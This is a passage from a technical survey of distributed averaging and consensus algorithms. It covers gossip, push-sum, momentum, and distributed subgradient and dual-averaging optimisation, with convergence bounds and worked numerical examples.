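The gap can be interpreted in terms of a random walk in which a walker at agent i moves to agent j with probability w_ij. Entry (i, j) of Wᵏ is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j after k steps, so x_i(k) is the expected starting value of the agent the walker has reached. On the path of four, a walker from agent 4 has a 1/64 chance of being at agent 1 after three steps, which is why agent 4 then holds 8/64. The agents agree once the probability of finding the walker at each agent no longer depends on where the walk began.

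With lazy Metropolis weights on a long path, the walker moves left or right with probability 1/4 each and otherwise stays put. Left and right moves mostly cancel, so after k steps the walker is typically about √(k/2) places from where it started. Crossing n places therefore takes on the order of n² steps. A square grid of n agents is only √n agents wide, so crossing it takes on the order of n steps. In d dimensions, the width is n^(1/d) and the crossing time is on the order of n^(2/d).

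Nedić and colleagues derive bounds for many networks from hitting times. The hitting time from i to j is the expected number of steps a walker starting at i takes to first reach j. The quantity 1/(1 − λ) is at most a constant times the largest hitting time in the network. The table lists their bounds for lazy Metropolis weights, omitting the factor ln(1/ε) that multiplies each bound. The last column, calculated from the eigenvalues, gives the number of steps that 100 agents need for a thousandfold reduction.

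| Network | Bound on the steps, up to a constant | Steps with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Path | n² | 28,000 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | n² | 17,900 |
| Star | n² | 1,365 |
| 2-D grid | n log n | about 530 |
| 2-D torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up) | n | 142 |
| k-D torus | n^(2/k) | 57 (4 × 5 × 5) |
| Geometric random graph | n log n | depends on the graph |
| Expander, Erdős–Rényi random graph | constant | depends on the graph |
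| Complete graph | constant | 10 |
| Any connected undirected graph | n² | |

A geometric random graph scatters the agents over a square and links those within a certain range, so it is a common model of wireless networks. An Erdős–Rényi graph links every pair of agents with the same probability, here just high enough to connect the whole network. Expanders are sparse graphs in which every group of up to half the agents has many links to the rest. Nedić and colleagues recommend expanders to anyone who can choose the network, because averaging on them takes few steps and few messages per step.

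Averaging also converges quickly on a hypercube of n agents, where each agent has a label of log₂ n bits and neighbours differ in exactly one bit. George Cybenko, who wanted processors to even out their workloads, showed that simple averaging takes on the order of log n steps on this network, as Olshevsky recounts in *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010). With lazy Metropolis weights, averaging takes 45 steps on a hypercube of 128 agents, each of which has seven links.

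Olshevsky proved the n² bound for arbitrary connected graphs in a 2014 paper. A random walk with ordinary Metropolis weights reaches any given agent within 6n² steps on average. Making the walk lazy at most doubles this to 12n², and standard inequalities then give λ < 1 − 1/(71n²). The constant is very conservative. On a long path, the gap 1 − λ is about 2.5/n², some 175 times the guaranteed minimum.

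### Why hubs slow averaging down

On a star, any two agents are at most two links apart, but 100 agents need 1,365 steps because the Metropolis rule sets each link's weight by the larger of the two degrees. The hub has degree n − 1, so every link gets the weight 1/(2(n − 1)), and a leaf moves only 1/198 of the way towards the hub at each step. The weights must be this small for the hub to give 99 neighbours equal weight and still keep a positive share for itself.

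The star converges much faster than its bound in the table suggests. Its spectral gap is exactly 1/(2(n − 1)), so the averaging time grows with n, not n². Hitting times overstate the averaging time because a walker looking for one particular leaf keeps landing on other leaves. With 100 agents, that search takes 19,800 steps on average. Averaging only requires that the walker's position no longer depend on the leaf where it started, and leaving that leaf takes 198 steps on average. The logarithm in the grid's bound is also an artefact of using hitting times.

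Two stars of 50 agents each, joined at their hubs, converge slowly. If one star starts at 0 and the other at 1, the whole difference must even out over a single link of weight 1/100. Diameter is a poor guide to speed under these weights, since no two agents here are more than three links apart, yet the network needs nearly two thirds as many steps as a path of the same size.

### The fastest weights

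Better weights can reduce the part of the delay that the weights cause. In *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging*, Xiao and Boyd (2004) asked which W averages fastest on a given undirected graph, allowing negative weights. The iteration then converges to the average from every starting point if and only if each row and column of W sums to one and all eigenvalues, apart from a single eigenvalue equal to 1, have magnitude less than one. The largest magnitude among those other eigenvalues is the long-run convergence factor.

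Minimising this factor over all permitted matrices is hard, because it is not a convex function of the weights. It becomes convex if i and j must give each other the same weight. Write J for the matrix whose entries are all 1/n. The task is then to find the smallest s for which some symmetric W, with the right zeros and rows that sum to one, satisfies

−sI ≼ W − J ≼ sI.

The notation means that all eigenvalues of W − J lie between −s and s. The problem is a semidefinite program, so efficient algorithms can find its global optimum.

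Xiao and Boyd compared the result with three simpler rules. The maximum-degree rule gives every link a weight of 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest degree in the network. Local-degree weights are the Metropolis weights without the lazy factor of 2. The third rule uses the best single weight for all links, which depends on the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. The step counts below are again for a thousandfold reduction and follow from their convergence factors and times.

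| Weights | 8 agents, 17 links: factor | Steps | 50 agents, 200 links: factor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-degree | 0.746 | 24 | 0.971 | 235 |
| Local-degree | 0.743 | 24 | 0.949 | 132 |
| Best constant | 0.655 | 17 | 0.947 | 127 |
| Optimal symmetric | 0.600 | 14 | 0.902 | 67 |

The larger network is a single random geometric graph, so the factor of two over local-degree weights may not hold on other networks. Xiao and Boyd cite a case where the advantage is far greater, two complete graphs joined by a bridge, on which the optimal weights outperform the maximum-degree rule by a factor that grows without limit as the network grows.

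Many of the optimal weights were negative. In the network of eight, the two middle agents gave −0.1 both to themselves and to each other, which Xiao and Boyd called "not an obvious choice of weights". In a star of 100 agents, the best symmetric choice puts 2/101 on every link, which leaves the hub with a weight of −0.96 on its own value. This makes the hub overshoot by design, and the number of steps falls from 1,365 to 346. On a path of four agents, by contrast, the best weights are the ordinary Metropolis weights of 1/2 on every link, which take 20 steps compared with 44 for the lazy ones.

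In 2004, general-purpose solvers could find the optimal weights for networks with about a thousand links, and a slower subgradient method could handle up to a hundred thousand.

### One pair at a time

In all these methods, every agent exchanges values with all its neighbours in each round. In randomised gossip, only two agents communicate at a time. In *Gossip Algorithms*, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues give each agent a clock that ticks at random, on average once per unit of time. When agent i's clock ticks, it contacts neighbour j with probability p_ij, and both replace their values with the average of the two. If the path of four agents starts at (8, 0, 0, 0) and agents 1 and 2 meet first, the values become (4, 4, 0, 0). If agents 2 and 3 meet next, they become (4, 2, 2, 0). Each exchange preserves the sum, so the agents don't need doubly stochastic weights or a common clock.

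Each tick amounts to multiplication by a random matrix. Let W̄ be the average of these matrices and λ₂ its second-largest eigenvalue. A pairwise average is a projection: if the same two agents average again straight away, nothing happens. It follows that the expected squared distance from the average, given the current deviations e, is eᵀW̄e after the next tick, which is at most λ₂ times the current squared distance. Boyd and colleagues define the averaging time as the number of ticks after which the error, relative to the length of the starting vector, is below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. They show that it lies between

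0.5 ln(1/ε) / ln(1/λ₂) and 3 ln(1/ε) / ln(1/λ₂).

If the contact probabilities form a symmetric matrix P, then λ₂ = 1 − (1 − λ₂(P))/n, so the averaging time is of the order of n ln(1/ε) / (1 − λ₂(P)) ticks. About n ticks occur per unit of time, so the factor of n cancels in real time, and gossip has the same kind of dependence on the spectral gap as synchronous averaging.

Gossip uses fewer messages than lazy Metropolis averaging on dense networks. In a complete graph of 100 agents who choose their partners uniformly, gossip reduces the root-mean-square error a thousandfold in 1,361 exchanges, or about 2,700 messages. Lazy Metropolis averaging needs ten rounds of 9,900 messages each for the same reduction. On a path, gossip can save few messages because each agent has at most two neighbours.

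The contact probabilities can also be optimised by a semidefinite program, and Boyd and colleagues devised a way for the agents to approximate the solution themselves, using averaging as a subroutine. On geometric random graphs, this optimisation speeds up convergence by at most a constant factor compared with choosing neighbours by a natural random walk. No choice of probabilities can make gossip finish in a constant number of rounds as the network grows. If each agent communicates with at most one other per round, the number of agents whose values depend on a given starting value can at most double each round, so information from one agent takes at least log₂ n rounds to reach all n agents.

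### A second number for each agent

Agents can also correct for hubs by keeping a second number. In *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis return to the update in which each agent takes the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values. This update favours well-connected agents. In an undirected network, agent i's influence on the outcome is proportional to d_i, its number of neighbours plus one. The agents can cancel this bias by running the update on two quantities in parallel, one starting at x_i/d_i and the other at 1/d_i, and dividing the first by the second. On the path with (8, 0, 0, 0), the two quantities settle at 0.8 and 0.4, and their ratio is the correct average of 2.

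On a star of any size, the disagreement in both quantities halves at each step in the long run, because the leaves can put half their weight on the hub. But on the worst graphs, plain averaging can take of the order of n³ steps, while lazy Metropolis weights never need more than the order of n². In simulations on geometric random graphs with ten added hubs, however, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis found that the two-number method scaled far better than a rule whose step size depends on the largest degree.

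Agents generally need a second number when links are one-way. Two neighbours on a two-way link can keep the columns of W correct by agreeing on a common weight, but an agent that only broadcasts doesn't know what weights its listeners use. *Push sum with transmission failures* (2015) notes that with asynchronous one-way messages, methods that keep one variable per agent generally cannot hold the average constant, so they drift away from it.

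Push-sum, which Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, introduced, repairs this by letting the sender divide up what it has. Each agent holds a sum s_i, which starts at its own value, and a weight v_i, which starts at 1. One step goes as follows:

1. The agent divides both s_i and v_i by its out-degree, the number of agents that receive its messages, counting itself.
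2. It sends one share of each to every listener and keeps one share.
3. It adds up all the shares it now has to get its new s_i and v_i.
4. Its estimate of the average is s_i / v_i.

For example, suppose agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 sends to agent 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. Agent 1 splits everything it holds three ways, and the other two agents each split what they hold two ways. They start with the values 9, 0 and 0, so the average is 3.

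| Step | Sums s | Weights v | Estimates s/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.83, 0.83, 1.33 | 3.60, 3.60, 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 4 | 0.94, 0.69, 1.36 | 2.65, 3.60, 2.94 |
| 3 | 2.83, 2.08, 4.08 | 1.00, 0.66, 1.34 | 2.85, 3.15, 3.04 |
| 4 | 2.99, 1.99, 4.03 | 1.00, 0.66, 1.33 | 2.98, 3.00, 3.02 |
| Limit | 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2/3, 4/3 | 3, 3, 3 |

The sums do not settle on a common value, because agent 3 receives more than agent 2. But the weights pass through the same network and are distorted in the same way, so dividing each sum by its weight removes the distortion. If the agents instead took the plain average of the values they received, they would agree on 4.

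Nedić and colleagues prove convergence by reducing push-sum to ordinary averaging. Every agent's new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimates, with weights that depend on the v's, so the theorem for B-connected networks applies. The sums always add up to the original total and the v's to n, so the only possible limit is the true average. The proof works only if the v's stay above some positive bound, and the bound it guarantees is tiny, at 1/n^(2nB), or 10⁻²⁰ for ten agents even when B is 1. In the original version of push-sum, agents contacted one another in pairs, and any agent could contact any other. Later work extended it to any strongly connected network and to lost packets, which would otherwise permanently remove part of the total.

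If one agent starts with weight 1 and all the others with 0, the ratios converge to the sum of the values instead of the average. If every value is also 1, that sum is the number of agents. *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* also covers random samples and quantiles.

### Why senders have to count their listeners

Push-sum requires each agent to know its out-degree, the number of agents that hear it, but a broadcaster may not know this. Agents need some such knowledge to compute the average, as two networks show. In the first, four agents in a path hold 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 1/2. In the second, agents A, B and C hold 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 2/3. A and B hear each other, B and C hear each other, and C also hears A, but A does not hear C. In both networks, each agent holding 0 hears one 1, and each agent holding 1 hears one 0 and one 1. Identical agents that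 follow the same deterministic rule and know only what they hear therefore cannot compute the correct average in both networks.

In both networks, an agent that starts at 0 receives messages from one agent, which started at 1, and an agent that starts at 1 receives messages from one agent of each kind. If all agents follow the same deterministic rule and have no names, agents with the same starting value receive the same messages and act the same way at every step, whichever network they are in. No such rule can therefore reach 1/2 in one network and 2/3 in the other. With push-sum, agents that start at 0 behave differently in the two networks from the first step, because A sends to two agents and splits its sum three ways, while an agent at the end of the path sends to one and splits its sum in two.

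Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *Fundamental limitations for anonymous distributed systems with broadcast communications*, proved the general result that agents that do not know their out-degree can compute only a very restricted set of functions. This holds even if they know the exact structure of the network but not their own place in it, or know their out-degree to within one. Telling the agents in the example that each has one or two listeners would therefore not help.

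The assumption of anonymity matters because agents with unique names could flood the network, each forwarding every starting value it has heard of. They would all know the average after a number of steps equal to the number of links between the two agents farthest apart, but each agent would have to store a table of n values. Nedić and colleagues describe a less demanding way for wireless devices to count their listeners. All agents first send a greeting at the same high power, then use the greetings they receive to estimate how far away the others are and work out who is within range of their normal signal.

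### Networks that change

The spectral-gap bound also holds if W changes from step to step, with λ as the largest of the matrices' second-largest singular values. But a network that is connected only when its links are combined over blocks of B steps may be disconnected at every individual step, in which case λ is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis showed that plain averaging can be extremely slow on such networks when links are one-way. In their example, half the agents start at 1 and the other half at −1. In the first step of each block, two agents, one from each half, exchange values. For most of the block, these two then average with their own halves, and each step multiplies the other half's contribution to their values by 2/n. The other agents in each half receive these values only in the last step, when little of that contribution remains. With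 ten agents and blocks of ten steps, halving the disagreement takes about 40 million steps. The time grows exponentially with the block length B, even though every agent always gives equal weight to the values it receives.

Plain averaging over two-way links can take exponential time, but not if each agent's degree stays constant. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms*, proved that it reduces the spread to a fraction ε within B + 4n³B ln(2n/ε) steps if each agent has the same degree whenever it has any links. The degrees matter because, as in the work on flocks, the quadratic measure of disagreement that suits a connected graph weights each agent by its degree. If the degrees never change, one measure works for all the graphs in the sequence. If agents only swap degrees with one another, the time can still be exponential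 in n, a result that Cao, Spielman and Morse had obtained earlier but not published.

The load-balancing algorithm that Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis proposed in *Convergence Speed* avoids the condition on degrees. Each agent finds its neighbour with the lowest value and, if that value is below its own, offers to transfer half the difference. Each agent accepts only the largest offer it receives. The sum of the values never changes, and every transfer reduces the total squared distance from the average.

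A short proof shows that the convergence time is polynomial. The values can be shifted and scaled so that their average is 0 and the largest magnitude is 1. Their total squared distance from the average is then at most n. When the agents are ordered by value, at least one pair of neighbours in the ordering must be at least 1/n apart. Within B steps a transfer has to cross that gap, and it reduces the squared distance by at least 1/(2n²). Each block of B steps therefore removes at least a fraction 1/(2n³) of the total, so the time is of the order of n³B. A later analysis improved this to n²B, with no further improvement for rules of this kind.

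### The quadratic barrier and a way past it

On a path of n agents, lazy Metropolis weights take on the order of n² steps, and better weights hardly reduce this. Agents can agree in at most n steps if each copies the neighbour on the side of a chosen leader, so that all end up with the leader's value. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis called this a "dictatorial" solution and excluded it by requiring every agent's starting value to have at least 1/(Cn) of the influence on the outcome, for some constant C. Under this requirement, any fixed linear rule on a path needs at least on the order of n²/C steps, even with negative weights.

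*A lower bound for distributed averaging algorithms* (2010) extended the result to nonlinear rules. It covers every rule in which an agent stores a single number and updates it by a differentiable function of its own and its neighbours' values, even if the function is tailored to the graph. Close to agreement, such a rule behaves like a linear one, and on a path of n agents every linear rule that finds the average has an eigenvalue between roughly 1 − 6/n² and 1. With 100 agents, reducing disagreement a thousandfold therefore takes at least about 11,500 steps. Metropolis weights need 14,000, so they are close to the limit. It also follows that no such rule can reach the exact average in finitely many steps on a fixed path of three or more agents, although this is possible on specially designed sequences of graphs.

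The smoothness condition is meant to stop an agent from packing a whole table of values into the digits of one real number and flooding the network with it. It also excludes some reasonable methods, including load balancing, in which an agent's next value depends on offers its neighbours receive from others. The bound does not apply to agents with more memory, which Olshevsky later used to converge faster than the bound allows.

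The 2014 rule of Olshevsky gives each agent a second number and adds momentum. With lazy Metropolis weights w_ij, agent i computes

y_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(k),

x_i(k+1) = y_i(k+1) + β (y_i(k+1) − y_i(k)), where β = 1 − 2/(9U + 1).

The sum includes agent i itself, and y_i starts at the same value as x_i. The first line is an ordinary averaging step. The second adds momentum by moving the value further in the direction y_i has just changed. U is an upper bound on n that all agents know. The squared distance from the average after k steps is at most 2(1 − 1/(9U))ᵏ times the initial one. If U is within a constant factor of n, the convergence time on any fixed connected graph grows in proportion to n. No method could do much better in the worst case, because information needs n − 1 steps to travel the length of a path. Olshevsky knew of no intuitive explanation of why momentum helps.

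When U equals the number of agents, the eigenvalues imply that a thousandfold reduction on a path of 100 agents takes about 5,600 steps in the long run with momentum and 28,000 without. On a path of 1,000 agents, it takes about 61,000 steps with momentum and 2.8 million without. The amount of momentum is set for the worst case, and it helps only if the spectral gap is smaller than 2/(9U + 1), which on a path requires at least 12 agents. A star of 100 agents has a larger gap, so momentum increases the number of steps from 1,365 to about 1,900.

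Needing to know U is a mild restriction in many systems. If a network starts with a known number of agents and some fail, the original count stays within a factor of five of the true number unless more than 80% are lost. A fivefold overestimate raises the number of steps for the path of 100 from 5,600 to about 20,000, which is still better than no momentum. Agents could also reach linear time without momentum by electing a leader, collecting the values along a tree and sending the average back. However, that method needs the tree to stay intact, while averaging with neighbours tolerates links that come and go.

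Olshevsky's proof does not cover changing networks either. In their survey, Nedić and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether any method of this type achieves linear time when the graph changes, or whether the quadratic time on fixed graphs can be improved if the agents do not know a bound on n.

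## From averaging to optimisation with the distributed subgradient method, 2007 to 2012

### One averaging step and one subgradient step

Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar turned consensus averaging into an optimisation method by adding a single term to it. They presented the idea at a conference in 2007, and the full account is Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*. Each agent i has a private convex objective f_i and repeats

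x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij(k) x_j(k) − α g_i(k),

where the sum includes agent i itself, α is the step size and g_i(k) is a subgradient of f_i at the agent's old value x_i(k). The weights may change from step to step with the network. Agents send each other only their current values, never their objectives or subgradients.

Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans had used an update of the same form in 1986, a weighted average plus the result of the processor's own computation. Nedić and Ozdaglar kept the changing network and left out the delays. The larger change was that each agent now has access only to its own f_i and has to get information about the other functions through averaging. In 1986 every processor had access to the whole objective, so the network only divided up the work, and a processor could in principle have found the minimum alone. The new model also drops the 1986 requirement that the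 objective be smooth.

### The convergence proof

The survey by Nedić and colleagues gives a short version of the proof for agents that each hold a single number and all start at the same point. The proof assumes that W is doubly stochastic and that no subgradient exceeds L in absolute value.

The proof follows y(k), the average of the n values. A doubly stochastic W leaves this average unchanged, so only the subgradient steps move it:

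y(k+1) = y(k) − α (g_1(k) + … + g_n(k)) / n.

The average estimate y(k) would take an ordinary subgradient step on the average objective f if every agent computed its subgradient at y(k). Agent i computes it at its own estimate x_i(k) instead, so the step has an error that depends on how far the agents' estimates are from y(k).

Let e(k) again be the list of the agents' deviations from the average, whose length averaging multiplies by at most λ at each step. The subgradient steps then disturb the agreement, but they add at most αL√n to the length, because each of the n agents moves by at most αL. The disturbance from the previous step counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of λ, the one before that by λ², and so on. Adding them up gives

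‖e(k)‖ ≤ αL√n (1 + λ + λ² + …) = αL√n / (1 − λ).

The agents' typical (root-mean-square) distance from y(k) is therefore at most αL/(1 − λ).

The last part of the proof measures progress towards a minimiser x* of f. By the definition of a subgradient, a step taken at the right point reduces the squared distance to x* by at least 2α times the excess f(y) − f(x*), apart from an overshoot of at most α²L². Computing the subgradient of f_i at x_i instead of y changes the relevant estimate by at most 2L|y − x_i|. Together with the bound on disagreement, this gives

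(y(k+1) − x*)² ≤ (y(k) − x*)² − 2α (f(y(k)) − f(x*)) + α²L² + 4α²L²/(1 − λ).

A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the excess cannot stay large for long. Adding up T of these inequalities and dividing by 2αT shows that the average excess over T steps is at most

D²/(2αT) + αL²/2 + 2αL²/(1 − λ),

where D is the initial distance from x*. The first term shrinks as T grows, while the other two stay fixed as long as α does. If the agents choose α = 1/√T beforehand, all three are of order 1/√T. A central machine has the first two terms as well, so only the last one comes from the network. Nedić and colleagues describe its factor 1/(1 − λ) as the "price of decentralization".

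Because f is convex, the same bound holds for f at the running average of the points y(k). No agent stores this average, but each can keep a running average of its own values, and the agents can average these at the end.

With this step size, reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − λ)²) steps. On a path, where 1/(1 − λ) grows as n², this is n⁴/ε². Agents that know L, n and the type of network can use a smaller step size on slower networks, which limits their disagreement. This reduces the number of steps to the order of 1/(ε²(1 − λ)), or n²/ε² on a path. Later experiments with neural networks examined whether real training runs slow down in this way.

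### What fails without each assumption

Doubly stochastic weights give every objective equal weight in the long run. If W is only row-stochastic, the agents minimise a weighted sum in which each f_i is weighted by π_i, its agent's entry in the stationary distribution. Suppose the four agents on a path have the objectives (x − a_i)², where the a_i are 8, 0, 0 and 0. With plain averaging and shrinking steps, they converge to 1.6 instead of 2, just as they do with plain averaging alone. Uneven influence did not cause this kind of error in the 1986 model, because every processor was working on the same function.

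The network must also be B-connected, with a positive lower bound on the weights in use. If it permanently splits into two groups, each group minimises the sum of its own members' objectives. The assumption that all agents start at the same point only simplifies the bound. Without it, the bound gains a term for the initial disagreement that decays at the rate λᵏ.

Convexity ensures that a subgradient at any point gives a lower bound on the whole function. Without convexity, the agents may agree on a local minimum that is not global. Convergence also requires that a minimiser exists. If every f_i(x) is e^(−x), the agents agree with one another, but their common value grows without bound.

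The bound L limits how far a subgradient step can move an agent. For the objectives |x − a_i|, L is 1. The slope of a squared objective has no limit, so a step size that is too large can make the agents overshoot by more and more. In practice, staying in a region where the slopes are bounded is enough.

### Where a constant step size stops

Consider two agents with the objectives

f_1(x) = (3/2)(x − 1)² and f_2(x) = (1/2)(x + 1)².

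On its own, agent 1 would stop at 1 and agent 2 would stop at −1. The slopes of their functions are 3(x − 1) and x + 1, which cancel at x = 0.5, so the average of the two functions is smallest there. Each agent gives its own value a weight of 3/4 and the other's a weight of 1/4. Both start at 0 and use a step size of 0.1.

At the first step, averaging changes nothing. Agent 1 has a slope of −3 and moves to 0.3, while agent 2 has a slope of 1 and moves to −0.1. At the second step, agent 1 averages to 0.2, and its slope of −2.1 moves it to 0.41. Agent 2 averages to 0 and moves to −0.09. The agents eventually stop at about 0.615 and 0.154.

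The two agents could not have stopped at 0.5, because averaging would leave them there but their slopes of −1.5 and 1.5 would move them to 0.65 and 0.35. They come to rest where averaging and the subgradient steps cancel out. At 0.615, averaging moves agent 1 down by 0.115 and its subgradient step moves it back up by the same amount. The slopes at the resting points are 1.15 in size and λ is 0.5, so αL/(1 − λ) is 0.23. Each agent is exactly this far from their average of 0.385, so the bound on disagreement can be tight.

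The average is also wrong, because agent 1's slope changes three times as fast as agent 2's, and the errors from computing slopes at two different points do not cancel. If both objectives had the same curvature, the average would be exactly right, although the agents would still disagree.

| Step size | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Average | Steps to get a thousand times closer to the resting point |
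|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.385 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.456 | 0.485 | 345 |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.499 | 3,450 |

A step size ten times smaller leaves roughly a tenth of the error and takes ten times as long. Any step size above about 0.566 makes the agents diverge.

The order of the two operations also matters. If the agents take their subgradient steps before averaging, a step size of 0.1 brings them to 0.565 and 0.304, because averaging halves the disagreement that the steps create. The error is smaller but does not disappear.

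If the step size shrinks towards zero, so does the disagreement between agents. Repeated averaging fades the disturbances from early steps, and recent disturbances are small because the steps are small. If the step sizes also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, the same conditions used for a single machine, all agents converge to the same minimiser.

The shrinking step size makes convergence slow. With a step size of 1/(k + 10), agent 2 needs about 6,000 steps to get within 0.001 of 0.5, and each further decimal digit takes ten times as many steps. A central machine with access to both objectives could keep the step size at 0.1 and get within 0.001 in 28 steps. From 2013 onwards, researchers found methods that keep the step size constant and still reach the exact minimum.

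### Larger networks and rounded messages

The 2009 analysis has the same weakness as the early proofs for averaging, in that its error bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, repaired this by using a better estimate of how fast averaging works. (Their paper appeared before the journal version of the one it improves.) Both bounds contain the constant

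C₁ = 1 + nB / (β(1 − β)),

where β is the factor by which disagreement is sure to shrink. If no weight in use is below η, the older analysis has β = 1 − η^((n−1)B) and the newer one β = 1 − η/(4n²). For 20 agents on a network that is connected at every step, with η = 1/3, C₁ falls from about 23 billion to about 96,000. The method itself is the same in both cases. Since this analysis allows any B-connected network, it also covers networks that are disconnected at every single step, for which the factor 1/(1 − λ) is useless.

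The same paper considers agents that can store and send only multiples of 1/Q. Each agent averages, takes its subgradient step and rounds the result down. Nedić and colleagues treat the rounding as a second disturbance, of up to 1/Q per component, alongside the subgradient step of up to αL. For vectors with m components, no agent is further from the network average than

2 (αL + √m/Q) (1 + nB / (β(1 − β))).

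A smaller α reduces the first part only, and the second part never fades because the agents keep rounding.

With coarse rounding, a smaller step size can even make the result worse. Suppose the two agents in the example round down to multiples of 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, they get stuck at 0.4 and −0.1, compared with 0.615 and 0.154 without rounding. With a step size of 0.01, they get stuck at 0 and −0.1. Agent 1's subgradient step is then only 0.03. Most of it offsets the decrease from averaging with agent 2's value, and rounding removes the rest. The agents have to send more digits to benefit from smaller steps.

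### Private constraints

Some agents can accept only certain values. A robot, for instance, may have to stay within an area whose limits only it knows. In *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks*, Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2008) give each agent i a closed convex set X_i, known only to that agent. The agents must agree on a point that lies in every set.

The first algorithm, projected consensus, leaves out the objectives. Each agent averages with its neighbours and then moves to the nearest point in its own constraint set. Suppose agent 1 accepts values from 0 to 1 and starts at 0, agent 2 accepts values from 0.8 to 3 and starts at 3, and each gives its own value a weight of 3/4. Without constraints, they would converge to 1.5. Instead, agent 1 moves to 0.75 and then to 1, the top of its range, where it stays, and agent 2 approaches 1 in ever smaller steps.

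Projection is not linear, so the algorithm as a whole is not a product of mixing matrices. Nedić and colleagues write each update as an ordinary averaging step plus a projection error. They prove that these errors tend to zero, so the process becomes almost linear in the long run. The agents converge to a common point that lies in all the sets.

To minimise the sum of the objectives over the common region, each agent averages, takes a subgradient step and then projects onto its own set. The paper proves that this method converges with suitable shrinking step sizes in two cases. In the first, all agents have the same set and the network may change over time. In the second, the sets differ, but every agent communicates with every other and all weights are 1/n. These results do not cover agents with different sets on a sparse network, which is the case that best fits the motivation.

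The proof for different sets also assumes that the common region contains a small ball. A point close to every set is then close to the region where they overlap, and the bound on its distance from that region is inversely proportional to the ball's radius. No such bound holds for two discs of radius 1 that touch at a single point. A point on their common tangent, 0.1 from where they touch, is only 0.005 from either disc, and a point 0.01 away is only 0.00005 from either. An agent's distance from each set would then be a poor measure of its distance from the only acceptable answer.

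### Averaging subgradients instead of positions

Duchi, Agarwal and Wainwright (2011), in *Dual Averaging for Distributed Optimization*, avoid much of the difficulty with projections by averaging a different quantity. All agents share a known constraint set X. Agent i keeps a running total z_i of subgradients as well as its current value x_i, and at step t it does the following:

1. It computes a subgradient g_i(t) of f_i at x_i(t).
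2. It averages the totals with its neighbours and adds its own subgradient: z_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij z_j(t) + g_i(t).
3. It computes x_i(t+1) as the point x in X that minimises z_i(t+1) x + ψ(x)/α(t).

The function ψ is a penalty that keeps x from changing sharply between iterations. With ψ(x) = x²/2, the last step multiplies z_i by −α(t) and takes the point in X nearest to the result. Other penalties suit other constraint sets, such as the set of probability vectors.

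The projection affects only x_i, which the agents never average. The totals follow a linear rule, and their average grows at each step by exactly the average of the new subgradients. x_i always equals −α z_i if there are no constraints, the step size α is constant, and ψ(x) = x²/2. The algorithm is then identical to the distributed subgradient method started at 0, and the two agents in the example would again stop at 0.615 and 0.154. The methods differ when there are constraints or the step size shrinks.

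Suppose R² is an upper bound on ψ at the minimiser. With the step size R√(1 − λ)/(4L√t), Duchi and colleagues show that after T steps the running average of every agent's own values has an excess of at most

8RL log(T√n) / √(T(1 − λ)).

To reach an accuracy of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − λ)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is n²/ε² on a cycle, n/ε² on a two-dimensional grid and 1/ε² on an expander. The best earlier bound for the projected subgradient method was n³/ε² for every network, so it gave no reason to expect some networks to be faster. Part of the improvement came from the analysis rather than the algorithm, since the later survey obtained the same dependence on 1 − λ for the unconstrained subgradient method with a tuned step size.

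The result also holds for random communication. If each link fails independently with probability ρ at every step, and both agents notice, the error bound grows by a factor of at most about 1/√(1 − ρ). Losing half the links therefore roughly doubles the number of steps. Agents can also use gossip, where one randomly chosen link is active per round. If each of the n agents has d neighbours, gossip needs about n times as many rounds, but each round uses one link instead of all of them, so the total number of messages falls by a factor of about d. The result also covers noisy subgradients. If the noise is independent between agents, the main part of the error it causes is of order 1/√(nT), so a larger network averages out more of it.

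Duchi and colleagues built a problem around the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement to show that the factor 1/(1 − λ) is unavoidable for this algorithm. The variable x must lie between −1 and 1. Agent i has the objective (c + v_i)x, where the numbers v_i follow that pattern and add up to zero, and their lowest value is v_1 = −1. The average objective is cx, which has its minimum at x = −1 when c is positive. But agent 1's own objective has slope c − 1, which is negative for small c, so agent 1 starts by moving away from −1.

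The total of agent 1 after t steps is about

ct − (1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ).

The first part comes from the average objective and grows steadily. The second is agent 1's private slope, which averaging spreads only slowly. While the second part is larger, agent 1 stays on the wrong side of zero. For c = 1/3 this lasts about 2.8/(1 − λ) steps, or about 11,400 steps on a path of 100 agents with lazy Metropolis weights. The argument applies to dual averaging with a quadratic penalty and a fixed, modest accuracy, so it does not rule out a faster algorithm. The factor 1/ε² has a separate justification, which is that even a central machine limited to subgradients needs that many steps in the worst case.

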